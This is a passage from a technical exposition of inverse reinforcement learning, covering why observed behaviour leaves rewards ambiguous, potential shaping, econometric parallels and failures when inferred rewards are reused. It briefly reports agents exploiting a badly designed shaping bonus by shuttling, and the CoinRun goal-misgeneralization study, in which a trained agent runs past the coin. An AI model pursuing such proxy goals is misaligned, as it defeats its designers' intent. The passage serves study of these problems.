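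A Bayesian observer can instead start with a prior that the agent's beliefs are probably close to the truth. This always produces an answer, but the data cannot change the relative probability of two explanations that predict the same behaviour. However long the record, the observer's odds between the viewer who misread the poster and the viewer who wanted a romance remain the same as in the prior. To change them, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, and could get it by asking the viewer before the film starts what sort of film they expect.

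## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. An IRL researcher could exclude it by assumption, much as economists assume local non-satiation, but this helps little because some nonzero rewards also make every policy optimal.

In a world with two states, A and B, an agent can stay where it is or move to the other state at each step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The rewards are 0 for staying in A, −9 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B and 10 for moving from B to A. Every policy is optimal, because an agent that starts in A earns a return of exactly 0 whatever it does, and an agent that starts in B earns exactly 10. This holds even though the rewards seem to penalise entering B and favour leaving it. For instance, an agent that starts in B earns $1/(1-0.9)=10$ by staying there for ever, and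 it also earns 10 by leaving immediately and then staying in A.

### Potential shaping

The same disguise fits any reward. Choose a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and let

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to speed up an agent's learning with extra rewards, without changing what it ought to learn.

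To see why it works, add up the extra rewards along any path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each later state appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Only the starting state's potential survives, and the agent can't do anything about where it starts. So every action value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $Q_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, and the differences between actions stay as they were:

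$$Q_2(s,a)-Q_2(s,b)=Q_1(s,a)-Q_1(s,b).$$

Optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents respond only to differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so shifting all of those values by $-\Phi(s)$ doesn't change their behaviour. A maximum causal entropy agent's behaviour doesn't change either, because its bonus for randomness depends on the policy and not on the reward, so its soft Q-function also shifts by $-\Phi(s)$.

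In the two-state world, let reward 1 pay 1 for staying in B and nothing otherwise. Shaping it with a potential of 0 at A and −10 at B gives reward 2:

| Step | Reward 1 | Action value | Reward 2 | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | −9 | 9 |
| stay in B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B to A | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | 18.1 |

Under reward 1, staying in B for ever is worth 10, so moving there from A is worth $0.9\times10=9$. Waiting a step in A first is worth $0.9\times9=8.1$, as is leaving B and coming straight back. Under reward 2, staying in B is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$, moving there from A is worth $-9+0.9\times20=9$, and leaving B is worth $10+0.9\times9=18.1$. The best policy under both rewards is to go to B and stay. The best action is also worth more than the alternative by the same amount under both rewards, 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, so a Boltzmann-rational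 agent with $\beta=1$ moves from A to B 71% of the time and stays in B 87% of the time under either reward.

Reading reward 2 as a list of likes and dislikes would give a badly mistaken picture of the agent. The 10 for leaving B only offsets the penalty of 9 for entering it. Because the 10 arrives one step later, it is worth exactly 9 at the time of entry, so entering B and then leaving gains the agent nothing.

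Extra rewards that don't come from a potential can change behaviour. Suppose a trainer wants the agent to find B faster and adds to reward 1 a bonus of 3 for each arrival there. The agent's best policy is now to shuttle between A and B for ever, which is worth about 15.8 starting from A, against 12 for going to B and staying. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of this kind. A potential-based bonus of 3 for arriving at B would come with a penalty of 3.33 for leaving B and 0.33 for each step spent there, so the agent would no longer gain by shuttling.

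Adding 5 to every reward at $\gamma=0.9$ is also potential shaping, with a potential of −50 everywhere. This leaves behaviour unchanged only if the task never ends. If the task can end, its end states must have zero potential, so the potential can't be −50 everywhere. An agent that earned an extra 5 per step would then have a reason to prolong the task.

The cancellation also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.5$, an agent with reward 1 still goes to B and stays, but an agent with reward 2 leaves B for the immediate 10 because staying for ever is worth only 4. It then never returns. The two rewards are equivalent only for an agent that discounts at 0.9, so an observer who misjudges the agent's discount factor will have the wrong set of equivalent rewards.

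Watching the agent while it learns need not help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its action-value estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably. A learner that gets reward 2 and starts with estimates of zero would behave throughout like one that gets reward 1 and starts with estimates of −10 for both actions in B.

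### Changes that go unnoticed in one environment

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment. But an observer usually watches an agent in just one environment, where more changes are undetectable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define two further kinds of change in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

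Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Suppose a film service has a "surprise me" button that plays a thriller or a comedy with equal probability. One viewer gets a reward of 4 from the thriller and 0 from the comedy, another gets the reverse, and a third gets 2 from either. The button's expected reward is 2 for all three, so if nothing else differs they press it equally often, even though the first two have opposite tastes. The observer might learn more from which genre each viewer picks from the menu. But the reward function can assign a different number to every combination of state, action and next state, so menu choices show how a viewer values the button's outcomes only if a thriller is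 worth the same to the viewer whether they picked it or the button played it.

Redistribution also allows any reward for steps that never happen, such as choosing to stay in A and ending up in B. It isn't possible if the reward depends only on the state and action, because the reward is then the same whichever state comes next. That is why earlier researchers didn't find it. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell had worked out the ambiguity for optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state, and Cao and others did so in 2021 for maximum-entropy agents whose rewards depend on the state and action.

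An optimality-preserving transformation is much more permissive. It allows any new reward $R_2$ for which some function $\Psi$ of the states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)\quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. Here $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. There is an easy recipe for making one. Pick any $\Psi$, give each optimal action an expected reward of $\Psi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$, and give every other action less. How much less doesn't matter.

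With $\Psi=0$ in both states, for example, the recipe allows a reward 3 that gives 0 for moving from A to B or for staying in B, −1,000 for staying in A and −0.001 for leaving B. An optimal agent with this reward behaves exactly like one with reward 1, even though reward 3 penalises staying in A a million times more heavily than leaving B.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and colleagues use these changes to state exactly how much an unlimited supply of data would reveal:

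| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| the whole Q-function | next-state redistribution |
| the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent, and $\beta$ | potential shaping and next-state redistribution |
| the policy of a maximum causal entropy agent, and $\alpha$ | potential shaping and next-state redistribution |
| the policy of an optimal agent that sometimes takes every optimal action | any optimality-preserving transformation |

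Each listed change to the reward leaves the observation the same, and any other reward that produces the same observation differs from the original only by one or more of these changes.

The first row follows from the earlier formula, which computes a reward from a Q-function and beliefs about the dynamics. If those beliefs are correct, the Q-function determines the expected reward of each action, but not how the reward depends on the next state.

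A policy contains less than this. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann rule gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

An observer who sees the agent move from A to B 71% of the time and stay in B 87% of the time can work out that the margins between the action values are 0.9 and 1.9. The observer can't work out the overall level of the action values in each state, because adding a constant to all the values in one state doesn't change the probabilities there. These unknown constants, one per state, make up a potential. The same argument applies to the entropy model, with soft action values in place of ordinary ones.

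An environment with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 expected rewards, one for each state and action. A noisy agent's policy gives 400 equations for these rewards, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom. If a single action is best in each state, an optimal agent's policy gives only 400 inequalities, which don't determine the exact value of any reward.

The last row of the table assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Under this assumption, an action the agent never takes must be worse than the ones it does take, so the zero reward fits only an agent that tries every action. Real agents may not meet this assumption. For example, a commuter with two equally good routes may use the same one every day. An observer who drops the assumption can no longer rule out the zero reward.

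### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that doesn't. A perfect agent reveals only which action is best, whereas the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes also reveals how much reward they lose. An optimal agent would never leave B, whether its reward was 3 or 1. With $\beta=1$, an agent with reward 3 would leave about half the time, since it loses almost no reward by leaving, and an agent with reward 1 would leave 13% of the time.

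Mistakes also take the agent to states it would otherwise avoid. An optimal agent with reward 1 that starts in B stays there, so the observer never sees what it would do in A. The reward in A could then be almost anything, as long as the reward for moving from B to A is low enough to keep the agent in B. A noisy agent eventually tries every action in every state it can reach, so the only rewards hidden for this reason are those for steps it could never take.

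All of this extra information comes from assuming that an agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. If it slipped 10% of the time regardless of the loss, an observer could not infer from its slips how much it preferred one action to the other. Even for a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too. For example, the agent's behaviour stays the same if every reward is doubled and $\beta$ is halved.

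The theorems also have a practical limit, because they assume that the observer knows each probability exactly. With $\beta=1$, an action that is worse by 10 turns up about once in 22,000 choices between two options. It will probably not appear in a record of a thousand choices, and the observer then won't be able to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100. In practice, a very reliable agent is therefore nearly as uninformative as a perfect one.

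### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues treat the data as a function $f$ of the reward and the thing the observer wants to compute as another function $g$. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2),$$

so that any two rewards the data can't separate give the same answer.

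If an observer watches a Boltzmann-rational agent and wants the best policy for the same environment, any reward that fits the data is enough. The rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, which both preserve optimal policies. This is why Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis could improve on the behaviour of imperfect agents without first finding a unique reward.

Noisy behaviour supports comparisons between any two policies, including bad ones, because shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant (the average of $-\Phi$ over the starting states) and redistribution doesn't change expected returns at all. Data from an optimal agent are safe only for finding the best policy. Suppose one policy waits one step in A, then moves to B and stays there, while another shuttles between A and B for ever. Starting from A, the first is better under reward 1, by 8.1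 to 0. Under reward 3 it is far worse, because the single step of waiting carries a penalty of 1,000 and shuttling is barely penalised. This would be a problem when training a new agent on the inferred reward because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and how the reward ranks the others then matters.

These guarantees hold only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Redistribution in particular can make a reward produce the wrong behaviour when it is reused in another environment. The guarantees also require the behavioural model to be right. If the agent's mistakes follow some other rule, the observer will misjudge from their frequencies how much reward each mistake loses, and the true reward may not be among the candidates.

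### The same ambiguity in econometrics

Econometricians had met this problem earlier, in models where hidden taste shocks replace the entropy model's bonus for randomness. They call these dynamic discrete choice models, because the agent picks repeatedly from a short list of options. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, date the research to John Rust, who showed in 1994, five years before the shaping paper, that a broad class of changes to the utilities leaves such a model's solution unchanged.

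Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that in a two-period model the data determine the utilities uniquely once the researcher has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the agent's current and future preferences for one reference option. They also proved that the data can't be used to choose these values, because whatever values the researcher picks, some set of utilities for the other options will fit the choices perfectly.

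Choices alone therefore can't reveal how patient an agent is, a result Magnac and Thesmar credit to earlier work by Charles Manski. For any forward-looking agent, there is a short-sighted agent that makes the same choices. In the two-state world, suppose an agent cares only about the present step and earns 8.1 for staying in A, 9 for moving to B, 10 for staying in B and 8.1 for leaving B. These rewards equal the patient agent's action values under reward 1, so the two agents behave identically.

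Arcidiacono and Miller extend Magnac and Thesmar's result beyond two periods. If the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of shocks, they can set one payoff in each state arbitrarily, and can choose a different reference option in each state. Shaping also has one free number per state, the potential. Magnac and Thesmar didn't describe their result as shaping, but Kang restates it that way: two rewards that depend on state and action produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a potential term.

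Econometricians usually deal with the free payoffs by declaring the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the researcher can find out what a new engine costs. Kang shows how the rest of the reward follows when the anchors earn zero. For a maximum causal entropy agent with $\alpha=1$, the soft value $V$ of each state satisfies

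$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor action and the expectation is over where it leads. This equation contains only things the observer knows, and it has one solution. The reward is then

$$R(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Under reward 1, such an agent moves from A to B 66.5% of the time and stays in B 84.4% of the time. Suppose the observer assumes that staying in A and leaving B both have zero reward. These two anchor actions have negative log-probabilities of 1.094 and 1.856, and both lead to A, so $V(A)=1.094/(1-0.9)=10.94$ and $V(B)=1.856+0.9\times10.94=11.70$. The second formula then gives a reward of $11.70-0.17-0.9\times11.70=1$ for staying in B and 0 for moving from A to B, so the observer recovers reward 1 exactly.

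An observer who instead assumes that staying earns nothing in either state will infer a reward of 9 for entering B and −10 for leaving it. The first observer concludes that the agent likes being in B, while the second concludes that it likes entering B and dislikes leaving. Kang correctly calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. But this also means that no behaviour can show the anchor to be wrong, even though the conclusion about what the agent likes depends on it. A known engine price is a good reason to choose one anchor over another, but convenience is not.

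Machine learning researchers have more often restricted the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the current state, shaping in the two-state world must use the same potential for A and B, which leaves only a constant undetermined. Behaviour can contradict this assumption. Under any such reward, B's advantage over A as a destination would be the same whether the agent was in A or B, so the two margins would be equal. The Boltzmann-rational agent's margins are 0.9 and 1.9, so no reward of this form fits its behaviour.

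Adversarial IRL builds the restriction into its training. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's, and is designed to split the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that even if the training works perfectly, the score is just the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which one could also find by counting the expert's choices. The split recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches its exact optimum.

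### Estimation from limited data

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification results from finite lists of states and actions to general spaces, which include continuous quantities such as a robot's joint angles. It also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent follows the entropy model, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The gap between the estimate's fit to the expert's behaviour and the best possible fit falls at the same rate, whereas earlier guarantees for this gap had improved only as $1/\sqrt n$. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can beat the new rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

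Mistakes that hardly affect behaviour add little to this error measure, and the theorem requires every change in the weights to affect behaviour somehow. If two sets of weights differ only by shaping, more demonstrations don't help to tell them apart.

Even the identifiable part is easy to estimate badly. A natural method is to choose the action values that minimise the squared error in the soft Q-function's defining equation over the steps in the log. But for each step, the log normally contains only one of the next states the action could have led to. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, even the correct action value then has an average squared error of $0.81\times25=20.25$. As Kang explains, this extra error doesn't shrink with more data, and it biases the estimate towards values that vary little from one next state to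 another. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and others published a method in 2025 that corrects for it.

An observer can also compare policies without estimating the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that under the entropy model with $\alpha=1$, using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as a stand-in for the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For the agent above, the stand-in rewards are −0.41 for moving from A to B, −1.09 for staying in A, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.86 for leaving B. Starting from A, going to B and staying there is worth −1.94, and staying in A for ever is worth −10.94. The difference is 9, as it is under reward 1.

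Researchers can also use the stand-in to predict how the agent would adapt if it lost one of its options, and how its return would then compare with its present return. All of this requires the original dynamics and discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction for errors in the estimated policy and dynamics, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples even when the estimates come from flexible machine learning methods. Earlier methods generally offered such intervals only if the researcher assumed a specific formula for the reward.

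Any policy that gives every action some probability has a stand-in reward, which is higher for the actions the agent takes more often. Under the entropy model, this reward produces exactly that policy. So if the reward can take any form, no such policy can count as evidence against the model, whereas a shopper's choices can fail a GARP test. Such a policy can contradict the model only if the observer restricts the reward in advance, for example by making it depend only on the state.

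## Observing an agent in several environments, and reusing the inferred reward

All of this ambiguity arises when an observer watches an agent in one environment, at one discount factor. In the two-state world, an agent with reward 1 and an agent with reward 2 behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9 but differently at 0.5. An observer who saw the agent at both discount factors could tell which of the two rewards it had.

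Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that further observation can remove from the ambiguity that it can't. They consider optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state. Multiplying such a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity, compare it to the choice between dollars and cents, and argue that an observer loses nothing by ignoring it. The other kind, experimental ambiguity, exists only because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in an environment that would resolve it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. The observer can move the walls so that x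 is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then heads for y, it likes y too.

An observer who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments to infer an agent's reward. Amin and Singh's method first finds the agent's best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and switching to another. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, an agent that stays when the gamble has a 50% chance of reaching the best state, but gambles when the chance is 75%, must value its current state at between 0.5 and 0.75. Each new environment halves this range, and the observer can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the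 logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh set that case aside.

Real experimenters have less control over the environment, but they can often add walls. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, they used a standard rule to choose among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. They tried about a thousand combinations of maze and setting, and even with the best one, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and they prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to eliminate nearly as many.

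The observer can also change the agent's incentives while keeping the environment the same. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward to the agent's unknown one. The amount of added reward at which the agent changes its choice shows how much it likes or dislikes a state. Because the observer knows this amount, it also fixes the scale of the unknown reward, leaving only the constant undetermined. The method assumes that the agent acts on the sum of the two rewards.

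Often nobody gets to choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that acts for a person in whatever tasks come up and sees a demonstration only when it does noticeably worse than the person would have done. The machine keeps a set of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction rules out the candidates on one side of the centre. For a reward made up of $d$ unknown numbers and a tolerated loss of $\epsilon$, the machine receives at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ corrections, even if an adversary picks the tasks. But it may never find the person's reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the first demonstration and will get no more corrections to learn from.

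### Two discount factors, or two sets of dynamics

Agents that make mistakes reveal more about their reward than agents that always act optimally, so observing them in two environments can be enough to identify it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for maximum causal entropy agents whose reward depends on the state and action. If two such agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

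The two-state world shows how this works. Suppose the agent has reward 1, and set the reward for staying in A to 0 to remove the constant. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour differ only by shaping, so they form a family with one unknown number, the potential $\phi$ of state B. At 0.5, they form another family, with unknown potential $\psi$:

| Step | Rewards that fit at 0.9 | Rewards that fit at 0.5 |
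|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | $0.9\phi$ | $0.5\psi$ |
| stay in B | $1-0.1\phi$ | $1-0.5\psi$ |
| B to A | $-\phi$ | $-\psi$ |

Reward 2 is the member of the 0.9 family with $\phi=-10$. If a reward belongs to both families, the last row gives $\phi=\psi$, and the second row then gives $0.9\phi=0.5\phi$. Both $\phi$ and $\psi$ are therefore 0, so only reward 1 belongs to both families. With $\alpha=1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, an agent with reward 1 moves from A to B 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time, compared with 2% and 5% for an agent with reward 2.

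In general, the formula that recovers the reward in the anchor method contains one thing that the observer doesn't know here, the soft values $V$. Writing it for both agents, now with a general $\alpha$, and subtracting removes the reward:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\big(V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')]\big)-\big(V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')]\big).$$

With 100 states and 5 actions, this gives 500 linear equations for 200 unknown values. The equations can determine at most 199 of these values, because adding a constant to the reward raises every value without affecting behaviour.

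Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in environment $i$. With $|S|$ states and $k$ actions, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

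$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The rank counts the independent equations. If only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies to a requirement on functions $f$ of the state:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]=\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,b]\ \text{ for all } s,a,b\;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ is constant}.$$

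In words, the condition is that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The two-state world meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different states.

Cao and colleagues tried the method on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from six different starting points but inferred the wrong reward. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. They used exact policies; with estimated policies, errors grow roughly in proportion to $1/(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$ in the two-state world. This factor is 2.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but 100 for 0.9 and 0.89.

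Two people with the same tastes but different, known degrees of patience are hard to find. The observer would need another source for their discount factors, since choices in one environment don't reveal them. A developer can set the discount factor when training a machine, but a network retrained with a different one may end up with a different goal. Changes in dynamics are easier to find, because an observer can watch one agent adapt as its surroundings change. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues found that observing agents that drifted off course 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other was enough to infer the reward.

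### Preferences that never affect a choice

Some preferences remain hidden no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a farmer who loves sunshine can't change the weather, so the farmer makes the same choices with or without this preference. Hausman's point about preferences over things that people never get to choose therefore has an exact counterpart in IRL. The missing information doesn't matter while the farmer can't control the weather, but it would matter a great deal to anyone predicting what the farmer would do with a machine that could.

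A deadline can take the place of a second environment. An agent with one step left cares only about the immediate reward, so its last choice separates that reward from the value of what comes later. With $\alpha=1$, an agent in A with one step left moves to B half the time if it has reward 1. If it has reward 2, it moves about once in 8,100 times, because it would lose 9 by entering B and have no time to collect the 10 for leaving. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour under a deadline identifies a reward that stays the same over time, provided the observer knows what the agent receives at the end.

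Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give an efficient test for this case. In a 5-by-5 grid with 15 steps, where moves sometimes went astray, they found that behaviour identified the reward up to a constant. It no longer did once they made it impossible to stay on the same square. This is probably because, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that has to move at every step alternates between black and white squares. It then receives any extra reward placed on every black square at the same steps whatever it does, so the extra reward doesn't affect its choices.

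### Assumptions that single out one reward

If more environments aren't available, the observer can still get a unique answer by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, meaning that the agent cares where it is but not what it has to do to get there. Cao and colleagues give an exact test of whether any reward of this form fits the observed policy. Rolland and colleagues point out that if one does, it is unique up to a constant under the same condition that applies to two discount factors.

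An anchor action requires outside knowledge of what that action is worth to the agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) relaxes this requirement. The observer can instead fix an average reward in each state, with any chosen weights on the actions:

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)=g(s).$$

In medicine, for example, hospital records might show how patients in each condition fare on average under the current mix of treatments. If the doctors' reward measures those outcomes, the records supply $g$ without anyone needing to know the value of any individual treatment.

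Sparsity is the assumption that the agent cares about few things. Of the rewards that fit the behaviour in the two-state world, only reward 1 is nonzero for just one step, so an observer who looks for the sparsest reward will choose it. The observer would still choose reward 1 if the agent's real reward were 9 for entering B and −10 for leaving it, because the behaviour would be the same. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, apply a similar idea to rewards that change over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline and makes each stretch with a constant reward as long as possible, which gives the explanation with the fewest changes. That explanation will be wrong for an agent whose tastes shift often.

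The observer may instead know which features the reward depends on. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates outside its control. Two versions of the model gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the firm's reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly. This assumption excludes anything else from the firm's objective.

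### Using the reward somewhere else

The remaining ambiguity can do damage when somebody uses the inferred reward in a new setting. Suppose an observer watches an agent with reward 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, settles on reward 2, and trains a machine on it with a discount factor of 0.5. If the machine starts in B, it collects the 10 for leaving and stays in A for ever. Its return under reward 1 is 0, the lowest possible, whereas staying in B would have earned 2.

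A much smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Shaping reward 1 with a potential of −200 at B gives −180 for entering B, 21 for each step spent there and 200 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped reward fits the original agent perfectly. At 0.89, staying in B is worth $21/0.11\approx191$ and leaving is worth 200, so the machine leaves.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1, the maximum. Their result covers any behavioural model under which shaping is undetectable, including all three standard ones, and any environment where actions affect what happens next. If the discount factor changes at all, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new setting is arbitrarily close to 1, which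 means they rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders.

This is a worst case, and it depends on allowing very large rewards. For a change from 0.9 to 0.89, the machine prefers to leave only if the potential of B is more than 100 below that of A. An observer who knew that all rewards were between -10 and 10 could rule out every such reward. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can avoid the result, for instance if the agent is known to get a reward for only one kind of step. But the true reward also has to satisfy the restriction.

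### When the dynamics change

Next-state redistribution can make an inferred reward misleading when the dynamics change. Suppose a viewer doesn't care which film the "surprise me" button plays, so the true reward for pressing it is always 0. A reward of +100 for a thriller and −100 for a comedy fits the viewer's behaviour equally well while the two are equally likely, because its average is also 0. If the service changes the odds to 51 to 49 in favour of thrillers, the average becomes $0.51\times100-0.49\times100=2$. An assistant using this reward would then press the button rather than play a film that the viewer values at 1.

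The observer can get other averages in the same way, such as 7 by replacing the 100s with 350s. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose odds have changed and any chosen value, some reward fits the original behaviour and gives the action that expected value in the new environment. The proof uses two linear equations for each such action. One keeps the expected reward the same under the old odds, and the other sets it to the chosen value under the new odds. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Skalse and Abate add that a change in a single state is enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, and that the distance between rewards that fit the behaviour can again reach its maximum.

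These results depend on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible. Shaping can still lead to bad behaviour in a new environment. Suppose rewards 1 and 2 attach to the agent's actions, and in the new environment the door out of B is locked, so an agent that tries to leave stays in B. Under reward 2, each attempt to leave earns 10 and choosing to stay earns only 2. A machine trained on reward 2 would go to B and try the locked door forever, which earns nothing under reward 1. The penalty of 9 for entering B was supposed to offset the 10 for leaving, but the machine incurs it only once.

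Rewards that vary with the next state also make identification harder. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Without this assumption, the observer would have to see each action under at least as many different sets of odds as the action has possible results. That is at least two sets for the "surprise me" button and at least a thousand for a robot arm that could end up in any of a thousand positions.

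An observer who wants to predict the right policy for one particular new environment may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from two environments is certain to produce the right policy in a third if and only if observing an agent in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. They tested this in a grid of 400 states where wind pushed the agent. The reward was not identifiable because the agent could not control the wind. After they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, observing a fifth added no information. The reward inferred from the four was still wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

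### CoinRun

Changing the environment can distinguish between two goals that lead a trained agent to behave the same way in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

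An observer with a complete record of the training levels could not have predicted this, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same actions in all of them. Amin and Singh call this experimental ambiguity. The new levels resolved part of the ambiguity, but they didn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the end or had merely learned to keep going right. To find out, an observer would need another kind of level, perhaps one that ends on the left.

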